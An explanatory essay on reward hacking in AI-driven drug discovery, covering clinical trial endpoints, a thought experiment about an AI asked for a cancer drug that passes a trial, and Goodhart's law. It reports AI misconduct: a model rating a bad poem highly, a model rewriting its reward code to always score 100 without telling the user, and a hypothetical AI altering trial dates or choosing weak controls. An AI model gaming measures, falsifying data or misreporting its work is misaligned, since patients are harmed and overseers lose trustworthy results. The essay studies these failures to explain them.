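# When an AI Finds a Treatment That Passes the Trial but Does Not Cure: Reward Hacking in Biomedical Research

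## What does a clinical trial test, and what is reward hacking?

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an AI system scores well on the stated measure of success without achieving what its designers meant the measure to track. In medicine the stated measure is usually the result of a clinical trial, an experiment in which researchers give a treatment to volunteers according to a written plan and record what happens to them. Regulators rely mainly on trials when they decide whether a company may sell a drug. A trial usually shows whether a number that the researchers chose in advance came out better in one group of patients than in another. A drug can improve that number without helping patients much, so a successful trial does not directly show that the drug cures people. An AI system asked for a cancer treatment that passes a trial would therefore look for one that improves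 the number.

### One drug, three phases

Imagine a pill for advanced lung cancer. It blocks a protein that the tumours need in order to grow, and it has shrunk tumours in mice. Before selling it in the United States, the manufacturer has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's medicines regulator, that the pill works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

In phase 1, doctors look for a safe dose. According to Stanford Medicine, the first few patients often get a low dose under close watch. If they have few or no side effects, the next few may get more, and so on until the doctors find the dose that seems most likely to work with acceptable side effects. These trials are small, sometimes with no more than a dozen people (National Cancer Institute, *What's a Phase III Clinical Trial?*). Suppose 24 patients take the imaginary pill and the doctors settle on 200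 milligrams a day.

Phase 2 gives a first indication of whether the pill affects the cancer. Forty patients take it, and in 10 of them the tumours shrink by at least the amount that the plan requires and stay that way for a minimum time. The response rate is the share of patients in whom this happens, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Patients whose tumours only stop growing do not count. FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018) explains that a tumour may stop growing for a while without any treatment, whereas shrinkage is an effect of the drug. The American Cancer Society's *Phases of Clinical Trials* sums up phase 2 in the question "Does the treatment work?" The response rate is only part of the answer, because nobody yet knows whether those ten patients will live longer than they would have on the standard treatment.

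To find that out, the company runs a phase 3 trial with 800 patients. All of them get standard chemotherapy. 400 also get the pill, and the other 400 get a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. The placebo patients are the control arm, and they show what would have happened without the new drug.

A computer assigns each patient to a group at random. Without this randomisation, doctors might give the new pill to their fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway. With 800 people, chance spreads age, fitness and other characteristics fairly evenly across the two groups, including characteristics nobody thought to measure. Blinding means that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, so their hopes cannot affect what they report. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which is draft advice to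 companies, warns that blinding can fail when a drug has noticeable effects. If the pill causes a rash, many patients will guess which group they are in.

The trial protocol is a written plan that sets out who may enrol, what they take, what the researchers measure and when, and how they will analyse the results. It also specifies the primary endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds. If the primary endpoint is survival and the pill only delays tumour growth, the trial has failed, even if the delay is long.

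### What the researchers count

The FDA distinguishes clinical endpoints, which describe how a patient feels, functions or survives, from surrogate endpoints, such as scan or blood test results. Researchers use a surrogate endpoint in place of a clinical one because they expect it to predict the clinical outcome.

Overall survival is the time from randomisation to death from any cause. Progression-free survival is the time from randomisation until the cancer measurably grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. For example, if a patient is randomised on 1 January, a scan on 1 June shows that her tumour has grown, and she dies on 1 December, her progression-free survival is five months and her overall survival is eleven.

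Some patients leave a trial before their disease is seen to progress. If a man moves abroad after seven months and his last scan showed no growth, the statisticians count him as progression-free for seven months and then stop counting him, which is called censoring. Censoring assumes, as the FDA states in its endpoint guidance, that the patients who leave the count run the same risk as those who stay. If people leave because they are getting sicker, the assumption is false and the result will look too good.

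FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), another draft, calls overall survival a "gold standard endpoint". The date of a death can be recorded without interpreting a scan. Overall survival also reflects a drug's harms, since a death from side effects counts the same as one from cancer. But it takes a long time to measure, and the treatments patients receive after the trial drug can make the comparison harder to interpret. Progression-free survival takes less time and fewer patients to measure, but a longer time without tumor growth does not always mean a longer life.

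### Reading the result

Suppose the phase 3 trial ends well. The median survival time, by which half the patients have died, is 12 months in the control group and 15 months in the pill group.

Researchers usually summarise such a difference as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients die in the two groups. Suppose that of every 1,000 patients alive at the start of a month, about 56 die during it in the control group and about 45 in the pill group. Dividing 45 by 56 gives a hazard ratio of roughly 0.8, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A ratio of 0.8 means that the death rate was about a fifth lower in the pill group, not that the pill saved a fifth of the patients. In advanced lung cancer, nearly everyone in both groups may eventually die of the disease.

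The difference could be due to luck. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the pill did nothing. A p-value of 0.005 means that 5 in every 1,000 trials of a useless pill would show such a difference, in either direction. (It does not mean that the pill has a 0.5% chance of being useless, a common misreading.) By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A useless drug has a 5% chance of producing such a result, but half of these results would favour the placebo, so the false-positive rate that matters to a regulator is 2.5%. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) expresses this rate as 250 false successes in 10,000 tests of inert substances. If the regulator requires two successful trials, the number drops to about 6, because the substance has to succeed by luck twice.

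Power is the opposite safeguard: the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. At 80% power, one trial in five of a drug that works as well as expected will miss it. Power depends on the number of deaths more than on the number of patients. For two equal groups, 80% power and the usual threshold, a standard approximation is

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln HR)²

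where ln HR is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. For a hazard ratio of 0.8 the answer is about 630 deaths, which is why the imaginary trial needed 800 patients. If the pill also stretches the median time to tumour growth from four months to six, and the rates are steady, the hazard ratio for progression-free survival is 0.67. Then about 190 events are enough. Companies therefore have a practical reason to prefer the earlier endpoint.

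With enough patients, almost any real difference becomes statistically significant. By the same formula, a trial that recorded about 13,000 progressions would usually detect a six-day delay in tumour growth. So the FDA also requires that it judge the effect clinically meaningful, although it says that even a small effect on survival may qualify.

How much a pass proves also depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. At 80% power, 80 of the good drugs pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so roughly one pass in five is false. Now suppose the trials are equally good but only 10 of the 1,000 drugs work. Eight good drugs pass, along with about 25 useless ones, so about three passes in four are false. The FDA draft concludes that when researchers understand neither the disease nor the drug's mechanism well, a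 single trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives.

This arithmetic bears on a current policy change at the FDA, which long expected two trials as a rule. In February 2026, Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for biological products, and Makary, then head of the agency, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. They argued that modern drugs come with a good deal of biological evidence, so a second trial is only one of several ways to establish that they work. Practice had already moved in that direction. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval was one. The policy now rests on the June 2026 draft, and public comment on it closed on 22 September, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And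 Clinical Supply*. The European Medicines Agency also accepts single trials, but it wants statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05".

The case for one trial is strongest where the biology is well understood. When nobody can explain how a drug works, much of the evidence that could substitute for a second trial is missing. Prasad and Makary themselves allow that the FDA may ask for more trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear.

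### Response, remission and cure

A response is something doctors can see on a scan. The FDA endpoint guidance describes a complete response as "no detectable evidence of tumor". Remission is a looser word that doctors use with patients when the signs of a cancer have shrunk or disappeared. Both words describe what tests find on a particular day. A cancer can grow back from a cluster of a few thousand cells, which is too small to show on a scan.

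Calling a cancer cured means predicting that it will not return, and no test on any given day can establish that. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026), a piece of journalism on the promises of AI companies, points out that people disagree about what "cure" means. It could mean that the disease can never come back. Epidemiologists often use a weaker notion, the statistical cure, which holds when people who had the cancer are indistinguishable from the general population after five years. For example, if 20 in every 1,000 people of a certain age die each year, the group meets the standard when 20 in every 1,000 former patients of that age die each year too. This is good evidence about the group, but it doesn't show that any one patient's cancer has gone, and some cancers, including some breast cancers, return after more than ten years.

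Five-year survival is the share of patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. Demsas puts it at nearly 100% for breast cancer that is still localised and about 33% once it has spread. The figure counts a person as a survivor whether she is free of cancer or close to death from it, and it leaves out everything after the fifth year. It can also rise without anyone living longer. For example, a woman whose cancer will kill her at 70 lowers the survival rate if doctors find it at 67, when she has symptoms. If a screening test finds it at 64 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 70 but counts as a five-year survivor. Demsas suggests that catching many cancers early would take medicine a good part of the way to a cure in the epidemiologists' sense. Early detection may well save lives, but a gap in five-year survival between early and late cancers is weak evidence that it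 does. A randomised trial of a treatment avoids this problem because it measures survival from randomisation in both groups.

Almost no cancer trial has cure as its endpoint. Researchers would have to follow patients for decades to confirm a cure, so they measure something they can observe sooner.

### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. Tumour size can serve as a proxy for longer life, and five-year survival as a proxy for cure. People who build AI systems depend on proxies for similar reasons. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, explains that the real goal often happens too rarely for a system to learn from, or is too hard to specify.

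One of their cases concerns the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In 2016 researchers trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring a higher numerical reward. The researchers wanted it to win the race, but they used the game's score as the reward, and the score goes up when the boat hits targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

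The program did not need to intend to cheat. It had no information that the race mattered. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) therefore places the fault in how people specify a task rather than in the learning algorithm. Anyone who had looked only at the score would have concluded that the program raced better than people do.

Dharna and colleagues separate cases where the reward itself is flawed, as in the boat race, from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment contains a loophole, such as a bug in a simulator. Similarly, in medicine, an endpoint may improve when patients do not, or the endpoint may be sound but the conduct of the trial may leave a loophole, for example if the sickest patients drop out of one group. Reward hacking describes the process that chose the pill, such as an AI system that searches millions of molecules for one that will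 improve the endpoint, and not the pill itself, which has no aims.

### Three gaps between a pass and an understood cure

A treatment can pass its trial without benefiting patients, by chance or because the endpoint did not track what patients care about. The FDA draft on survival describes several drug programmes in which overall survival went in the opposite direction from early endpoints such as response rate. In some of them the drug acted on the tumours, but its toxicity outweighed the gain and survival got worse. This can happen even when biologists know exactly how the drug attacks a tumour.

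A treatment can also benefit patients without curing them. The imaginary lung cancer pill adds three months of life but cures nobody. Imatinib, a drug for a form of leukaemia, shows how large the benefit can be. The FDA approved it in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, a surrogate endpoint. Prasad and Makary cite Swedish data in which patients' life expectancy later returned to normal, and they describe the science of the drug's mechanism as sound. Yet many patients are not cured and have to keep taking it to keep the leukaemia under control.

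The last gap is between curing a disease and understanding how the cure works. Suppose a drug passes its trial, and the cancer disappears in all 400 patients who take it and has not returned twenty years later, but no one can find out how the drug works. Doctors would still have trouble predicting which other patients it would not help, or which changes in the dose or in a patient's other medicines might stop it from working.

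## What happens when an AI is told to find a cancer treatment that passes a trial?

Suppose a drug company tells an AI system to find a treatment for advanced lung cancer that passes a phase 3 trial. The company describes the result it wants because it does not know the steps. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, points out in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) that if people knew every step to curing cancer, they could do it themselves. So the AI works out the steps, and the company checks whether the trial succeeds.

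Say the trial is set up like the one for the imaginary pill, with 400 patients in each group, and its primary endpoint is progression-free survival.

### What would satisfy the instruction

The AI might find a real cure. Ten years later, nearly all of the 400 patients who took it would be alive and free of cancer. The trial would have succeeded long before then, because tumours would have kept growing in the control group while hardly any grew in the treatment group.

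The AI might find a drug that shrinks tumours without lengthening life. For example, the median time until the cancer grows might rise from four months to six, while median survival is 12 months in both groups. This could happen if the drug kills the sensitive cancer cells and leaves the resistant ones, which then grow faster because they have less competition for space and blood. The scans and statistics are correct, and the drug passes because the company chose time until the cancer grows as the primary endpoint. It would have failed if the company had chosen overall survival.

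A drug can also work only in the kind of patient who enrols. Suppose the kidneys clear a drug from the body, and the trial protocol excludes people with weak kidneys. The patients in the trial live three months longer. In people with weak kidneys, the drug builds up to toxic levels and shortens life by four months. If half of the patients in ordinary clinics have weak kidneys, the drug shortens life there by about two weeks on average.

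An ordinary drug will pass if the control arm is weak enough. Suppose the best existing drug gives a median survival of 15 months and an older one gives 12. The AI changes a few atoms of the better drug without changing how it works, and proposes a trial against the older one. The hazard ratio is about 0.8, so with enough patients the copy passes even if the endpoint is overall survival, though it is no better than a drug patients could already get.

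Finally, the AI might alter the data. If it manages the trial's records, it could move each date of tumour growth in the treatment group two months later. This would raise the median time to growth from about four months to about six, even if the drug had no effect. More subtly, it could classify borderline scans as growth in the control group and as no growth in the treatment group.

Each of these counts as one pass, and nothing in the instruction favours the cure. A list of a million molecules might include one that cures lung cancer and 1,000 that delay tumour growth without lengthening life. An AI that predicted trial results perfectly and went through the list in random order until it found a pass would have about a one in 1,000 chance of returning the cure. Nobody knows the real proportions, but drugs that slow a cancer for a while are much more common than drugs that cure it. The AI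 could therefore produce a disappointing result without preferring bad drugs or deceiving anyone.

### How much the AI controls

Which of these results the AI can return depends on its level of control.

| What the AI decides | What could pass | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment only | A real cure; a drug that shrinks tumours without lengthening life; a drug that works only in the kind of patient enrolled | Barring luck, the treatment improved the endpoint in these patients |
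| The treatment and the protocol | Any of those, or an ordinary drug tested against a weak control arm | Barring luck, the treatment did better than a comparison that the AI chose |
| The treatment, the protocol, the data and the report | Any of those, or any substance at all with altered data | The AI produced a report of a successful trial |

If the AI controls only the treatment, it supplies a molecule and people do everything else. It can still arrive at the drug that harms people with weak kidneys, because that drug does well under the protocol people wrote. If it also controls the protocol, it can start from almost any mildly active drug and exclude the patients the drug would harm. An AI that controls the data doesn't need to do any biology, because it can change a column of dates in seconds instead of spending years finding a drug.

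An AI's behaviour depends on what it is able to think of as well as what people allow it to do. In an interview with Carnegie Council (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that chess programs never think of bribing the referee or hypnotising the opponent because they are "too stupid". In his *Book Review* (2020) of a book by Russell, Alexander describes a robot that is rewarded when its owner thanks it for completing a task. A weak robot may have no better way to earn thanks than to take out the rubbish, but a strong one with the same reward can threaten the owner at gunpoint until he thanks it a million times. Good behaviour from a weaker system is therefore limited evidence about a stronger one, so a company whose AI handled trial records safely last year would have to check again after an upgrade.

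Limiting the AI to the treatment rules out fraud but still leaves it with a good deal of power. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario in which people keep a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than any human, in a cave without an internet connection and ask it for a cancer cure. They mass-produce the chemical it gives them and inject it into millions of people. The cave would not stop an AI that wanted to do harm. The trial thought experiment doesn't require a hostile AI, but there too people would give patients a substance they may not understand.

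The company could add conditions to the instruction, such as requiring overall survival as the endpoint. The drug that only shrinks tumours would then fail, although the trial would take longer. The drug that harms people with weak kidneys would fail if the trial had to enrol patients like those in ordinary clinics. Using the best existing treatment as the control would rule out the copy of an existing drug, and giving the records to independent staff would prevent the data from being altered. Apart from those that pass by chance, the remaining treatments would help typical patients live longer than the best alternative does. Most would still not be cures, because a treatment can pass by extending life by three months.

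These conditions work because the company already had a list of the ways to pass. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses a self-driving car to show what happens when people have to discover the list as they go. If a passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible, the car drives at 180 miles an hour. If he adds that it must obey the speed limit, the car swerves through traffic to stay at the limit and may push other cars aside. Eventually he adds enough conditions for the car to drive roughly like a skilled human in a hurry. Russell thinks this can work for driving, where engineers can use simulators and safety drivers to find failures, but not for a superintelligent system with global effects, where people would have no chance to try again. Drug trials fall between these cases. A bad drug harms a limited number of people and regulators can withdraw it, but the problem may become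 clear only after years of deaths.

Conditions can also be too strict. Alexander considers the order to cure cancer "without causing any humans to die". A cure that saves a million people will save someone who later commits murder, so the order, taken literally, forbids the cure. Similarly, a company that told its AI never to propose a drug that could kill a patient would rule out many useful chemotherapies.

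### Earlier versions of the thought experiment

Writers on AI safety have long used cancer as an example, but their stories differ in what goes wrong. In *Human Compatible*, people ask a future superintelligent system to find a cure as quickly as possible, since someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the published biomedical research and has millions of untested compounds to try. Within weeks, it gives everyone alive several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

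Russell explains that people often leave something they care about out of an objective, and that the system's best solution may then push that thing to an extreme. In this story, they left out the health of the people on whom the system would test drugs. The trials would have billions of participants and might be excellent, and the resulting drug might really cure cancer. The story is therefore about the harmful side effects of reaching a goal, and it doesn't depend on a trial that passes an ineffective drug.

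In Alexander's version, the AI has to balance how much cancer remains, how quickly it goes and how likely the plan is to succeed. Launching all of a nuclear base's missiles and killing everyone does well on all three, because it would quickly leave no cancer at all and is certain to work, whereas a new medicine might not. Killing everyone is the worst possible side effect, but the example also shows a flaw in the measure, since the amount of cancer in the world can fall to zero without anyone being cured.

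The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has described a smaller case in which the measure differs more clearly from the goal. An AI sees examples of surgeons cutting out tumours, each scored roughly by how many cancer cells remained in the patient. It can then cut out a tumour with a scalpel, cut it out more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. If it only imitates the surgeons, it will use the scalpel, which is safe but cannot do much better than the best surgery it has seen. The laser and the acid both score higher, and the acid scores highest because it leaves no cancer cells.

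Armstrong proposes that the AI look at what else was true of the successful operations. Their patients tended to survive the surgery and live for some years after it. They thanked the surgeon more often. Because they lived longer, they also paid more tax and were more likely to develop dementia. They complained more about pain, since patients whose operations had failed complained about other things. The AI then tries to raise the score while keeping this pattern intact, so it would favor laser surgery, which preserves most of the pattern, over acid, which destroys it.

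Taken literally, the rule would also make the AI preserve the bad parts of the pattern, for example by causing some unnecessary pain and prodding patients to fill in their tax returns. Armstrong therefore has the AI ask people which features they want and which it may ignore. It should not maximise even the good features without limit. Freedom from pain normally goes with a good life, but a patient kept constantly drugged is also free of pain, so the AI should stop when the usual connections between the features start to break down. It should also begin with small changes and ask for feedback as it goes.

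The remedy would help with some of the lung cancer results. Patients whose tumours shrank under earlier successful drugs probably also regained weight, spent fewer nights in hospital and lived longer, so a new drug that shrinks tumours without changing any of these things should be suspect. But the most important feature, longer life, still takes years to observe. The remedy would also miss the copy of an existing drug, which would show the whole healthy pattern because the fault lies in the comparison and not in the drug. It would miss altered records too, since the AI could make them show any pattern. A real cure might even look suspicious, because cured patients would stop coming to the clinic, and patients with advanced lung cancer rarely stop because they are well.

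Acid and missiles are also easy to catch. An ordinary trial that measures overall survival would expose the acid on the first day. A drug that shrinks tumours without lengthening life is harder to catch. The patient sees a smaller tumour on her scan, feels encouraged, and dies at about the time she would have died anyway. Her doctor cannot tell from her case alone that the drug did not help, which is why researchers use control arms. If the AI has found a way to pass the trial without helping patients, people have lost the tool they would normally use to notice that the drug does not work.

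The closest everyday comparison is probably Krakovna and colleagues' example of a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers. Nothing terrible happens, but the mark no longer shows that the student has learned the material.

The clinical-trial version does not seem to have a standard source. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a similar problem. In its experiment, a program learned to clean a simple simulated world and was rewarded for what a sensor reported instead of what it had actually cleaned. Without any prompting, the program found two ways to exploit the difference. The paper compares this to AI tools that design biological sequences and score them with an automated toxicity test, which a sequence may pass without being safe. It offers the comparison as a reason for future work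 and reports no biological experiments.

### Would a capable AI know what people meant?

An AI that could design a cancer drug would surely know that people run trials because they want patients to live longer. It seems strange that a system could understand protein chemistry but misunderstand an instruction that any nurse would understand.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* accepts that the AI would understand what people meant, but argues that building a system to carry out a command does not make it care what the people who gave the command would like. Alexander compares this to contraception. People use condoms even though they know that evolution gave them a sex drive because sex leads to children. Knowing why they have the drive does not make them want children.

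The same thing can happen in training. Suppose developers build two versions of a drug-finding system. The first proposes only drugs that it predicts will lengthen life, and 10% of them pass a simulated trial. The second proposes any drug that it predicts will pass, and 30% do. Both versions could, if asked, identify equally well which drugs would help patients. But developers who select for passes will keep the second version. Its ability to recognize what they wanted doesn't affect the selection, and could even help it avoid the kinds of drug that a reviewer would question.

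Alexander's 2016 argument applies better to a program that learns only from a reward than to a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with a good idea of what people ordinarily mean by a treatment. Developers then train them to follow instructions as people intend them, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

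The missiles are therefore a poor prediction of what a language model would do if asked to cure cancer. Language models represent phrases as points in a mathematical space, where phrases with similar meanings lie close together. "Cure cancer" should be a long way from "kill everyone", so developers could even add a check that reduces the reward for any action whose description lies too far from the goal. This check would stop the missiles, but it would let through a drug that shrinks tumours without lengthening life, because "shrink the tumours of lung cancer patients" lies very close to "treat lung cancer".

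There is also evidence that language models sometimes act against their own reasoning about what would be right. In a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model rated a user's poem highly although it had judged the poem to be bad in its own reasoning. In another example, a model changed the code for its own reward so that it always returned a perfect score of 100, and did not tell the user. This is close to altering the trial data. Anthropic designed the study to test whether models that had learned milder forms of gaming would go on to change their own reward, so the examples show what can happen, not how often it happens in normal use.

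More recent cases suggest that the problem also occurs outside such tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, describes many cases this year in which reward hacking looked deliberate and planned. It cites Thaman's finding that the model explicitly stated its reasoning in 72% of reward hacking episodes. This figure doesn't measure how common hacking is, because it covers only episodes in which a model hacked. But it is evidence against the idea that models game their tasks only because they misunderstand them.

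How far Alexander's reply holds for a language model therefore depends on what its developers reward. If someone asks a chatbot to explain a trial result, a human rater can often judge whether the answer was what the person wanted, so training roughly rewards the intended thing. But developers also increasingly train models on long tasks that are scored automatically. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that they must design these tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This is hard in drug discovery, because no rater can look at a molecule and judge whether it will lengthen lives, and waiting for several hundred deaths would take years. Developers will be tempted to train on something quicker, such as predicted tumour shrinkage or simulated trials. If they do, training will again favour the version that passes more often.

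Telling the AI to do whatever its users want does not solve the problem, because an AI can change what people want. Alexander's extreme example is an AI that finds it easier to persuade its programmer to want a nuclear war than to develop a medicine. In a much more ordinary case, a drug-finding AI could write a convincing argument that patients value delayed tumour growth most, and the company might come to agree.

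Russell would have the AI treat instructions and rewards as evidence about what people want, an approach he develops in the theory of assistance games. Such an AI would take a passed trial as a sign that a drug probably helps patients. It would have no reason to choose a weak control arm, because beating a poor treatment is little evidence that a drug helps anyone.

It also matters whose wishes the evidence is about. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses medical treatment as an example of a decision where the preferences are not known at the start, and lists patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers among the people who have them. The drug company is not on the list, though in this case it gives the instruction. If its managers mainly want a product they can sell, a drug that delays tumour growth and passes the trial is what they meant, and an AI that faithfully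 served their intention would give them that drug.

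## Why does searching harder for a pass weaken what a pass proves?

Even a company that only wants drugs that help patients has to judge candidates by measurements, and measurements contain errors. If it tests a single drug, an error is as likely to lower the drug's score as to raise it. But when the company tests 10,000 drugs and keeps the one with the highest score, the errors in that score are probably in the drug's favour, because they helped it win. An AI system can search through far more candidates than a team of chemists can, so errors have more chances to decide which drug is chosen.

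### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them to control something. A later, better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a rule requiring banks to hold 3% capital reserves. Accountants then arrange the balance sheet so that as much as possible counts as reserves, and the figure becomes a poorer guide to whether the bank is stable.

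The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong, as the blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues. Schools teach to the exam, yet a student who passes a physics exam still usually knows more physics than one who fails. A more useful question is how the link between a proxy and a goal breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which Garrabrant first set out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

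Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a company tests 100 drugs in phase 2 trials of 40 patients each, and every drug really shrinks tumours in 20% of patients. A typical drug will produce eight responses. The luckiest will produce about 15 and look almost twice as good as the others, but in its next trial it will probably fall back to about eight. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus random noise, and conclude that no inexact measure avoids this effect. It is the mildest of the four. If noise is the only problem, *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises picking the highest scorer anyway, because it is still the best bet even though it will fall short of its score.

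In extremal Goodhart, a relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, suppose that higher doses of existing chemotherapies shrink tumours more, and that patients on those doses live longer. An AI told to maximise shrinkage might choose a dose so far above the existing range that it destroys the bone marrow, and patients with hardly any tumour left die of infections.

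Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for this. People may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through doses at which the harm was too small to notice. Or a different process may take over past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than noise because the change is sharp. Choosing a candidate that scores well but still resembles drugs with existing data partly addresses the problem. But a real cure would also be an extreme result, so a cautious search might miss it.

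Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Suppose patients with little of a certain tumour protein in their blood live longer, because small tumours release less of it. A drug that stops tumours from releasing the protein will improve the test result without changing the cancer. The test would still help a doctor predict which untreated patients will live longest, because measuring the protein does not alter how much of it the tumour releases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automated grader may learn to reward length, and selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

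Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A company that earns money only from passes may choose a weak control arm, and an AI that is rewarded for passes may alter the dates of scans if it can reach them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret from ordinary adversaries, for instance by not telling employees how their employer evaluates them. This would hardly work in a drug trial, because the people who run it have to know its primary endpoint.

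*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right, since noise would mislead a company even if nobody had put pressure on the measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, warns that the four categories help researchers design tests but do not establish which mechanism caused a given failure. For example, a drug that passed on tumour shrinkage but did not lengthen life may have passed by luck, or it may have been too toxic. A company would repeat the trial in the first case and lower the dose in the second.

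### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined the term Goodhart's Curse for what happens when a powerful search optimizes an imperfect proxy. High proxy values are unusually common where the proxy overstates how well the goal is met, so a search for high values tends to find the proxy's errors, even though it does not target them.

The idea builds on the optimizer's curse from decision analysis, which Arbital illustrates with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates are typically off by $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten. Selection therefore favours the options that people understand least. In a search for drugs, these could be molecules unlike any researchers have tested, for which predictions can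 be far too high or far too low.

How much damage this does depends on the errors. Suppose a computer model predicts how many months of life each molecule would add. The true effects and the model's errors each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one month. The best-looking of 100 molecules will have a predicted benefit of about 3.5 months, of which 1.8 are real. The best-looking of 10,000 will have a predicted benefit of about 5.4 months, of which 2.7 are real. The larger search overestimates the benefit by more but still finds a better drug. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that in cases like this, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice.

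Now suppose that one molecule in 1,000 has some feature that adds 20 months to the prediction without lengthening anyone's life. A search of 100 molecules will probably not find one. A search of 10,000 will find about ten, and one of these will almost certainly have the highest prediction. That molecule will add only about one month of life on average, so the company ends up with a worse drug after searching a hundred times as many molecules.

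*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the law is strong, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse result. So a company needs to know how often its measure is badly wrong, which it cannot learn from the average error.

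A good correlation on past drugs does not guarantee that a search will find a drug that works. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature on which the worst output does very well, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. As long as the worst output is rare, the reward correlates with quality in ordinary samples, but a search for the highest reward will still pick that output.

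The usual statistical remedy is to distrust very high estimates, especially uncertain ones. Arbital points out that this works only if people have judged the uncertainty correctly. If they have underestimated it for some kind of molecule, a wide search will tend to find molecules of that kind.

### Ten thousand candidates

Repeating a trial weeds out most drugs that passed by luck, but not drugs that passed because of a flaw in what the trial measures. Suppose companies test 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are effective. As before, a trial passes 80% of the effective drugs and 2.5% of the ineffective ones. One trial then passes 80 effective drugs and about 248 ineffective ones, so 24% of the drugs that passed are effective. If the companies run a second trial of every drug that passed, it rejects 16 of the 80 effective drugs and all but about six of the ineffective ones, so 91% of the remaining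 drugs are effective.

This calculation assumes that an ineffective drug passes only by chance, independently in each trial. Suppose instead that 1% of the ineffective drugs (99 drugs) exploit a flaw in the endpoint, as the drug that hides a tumour protein does. These drugs move the endpoint as reliably as effective drugs do, so each has an 80% chance of passing any given trial. After two trials, about 63 of them remain, alongside the 64 effective drugs and six ineffective drugs that passed by chance, so only 48% of the remaining drugs are effective. If 10% of the ineffective drugs exploit the flaw, about 634 of them remain, and only 9% of the remaining drugs are effective.

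| Share of ineffective drugs that exploit the flaw | Real passes after one trial | After two trials | After three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| 10% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

A third trial makes almost no difference once there is a flaw. Effective drugs and drugs that exploit the flaw drop out at the same rate, so the companies are left with roughly the mixture they started with, which is 100 effective drugs to either 99 or 990 that exploit the flaw. Larger trials would not help either, because they make both kinds of drug more likely to pass.

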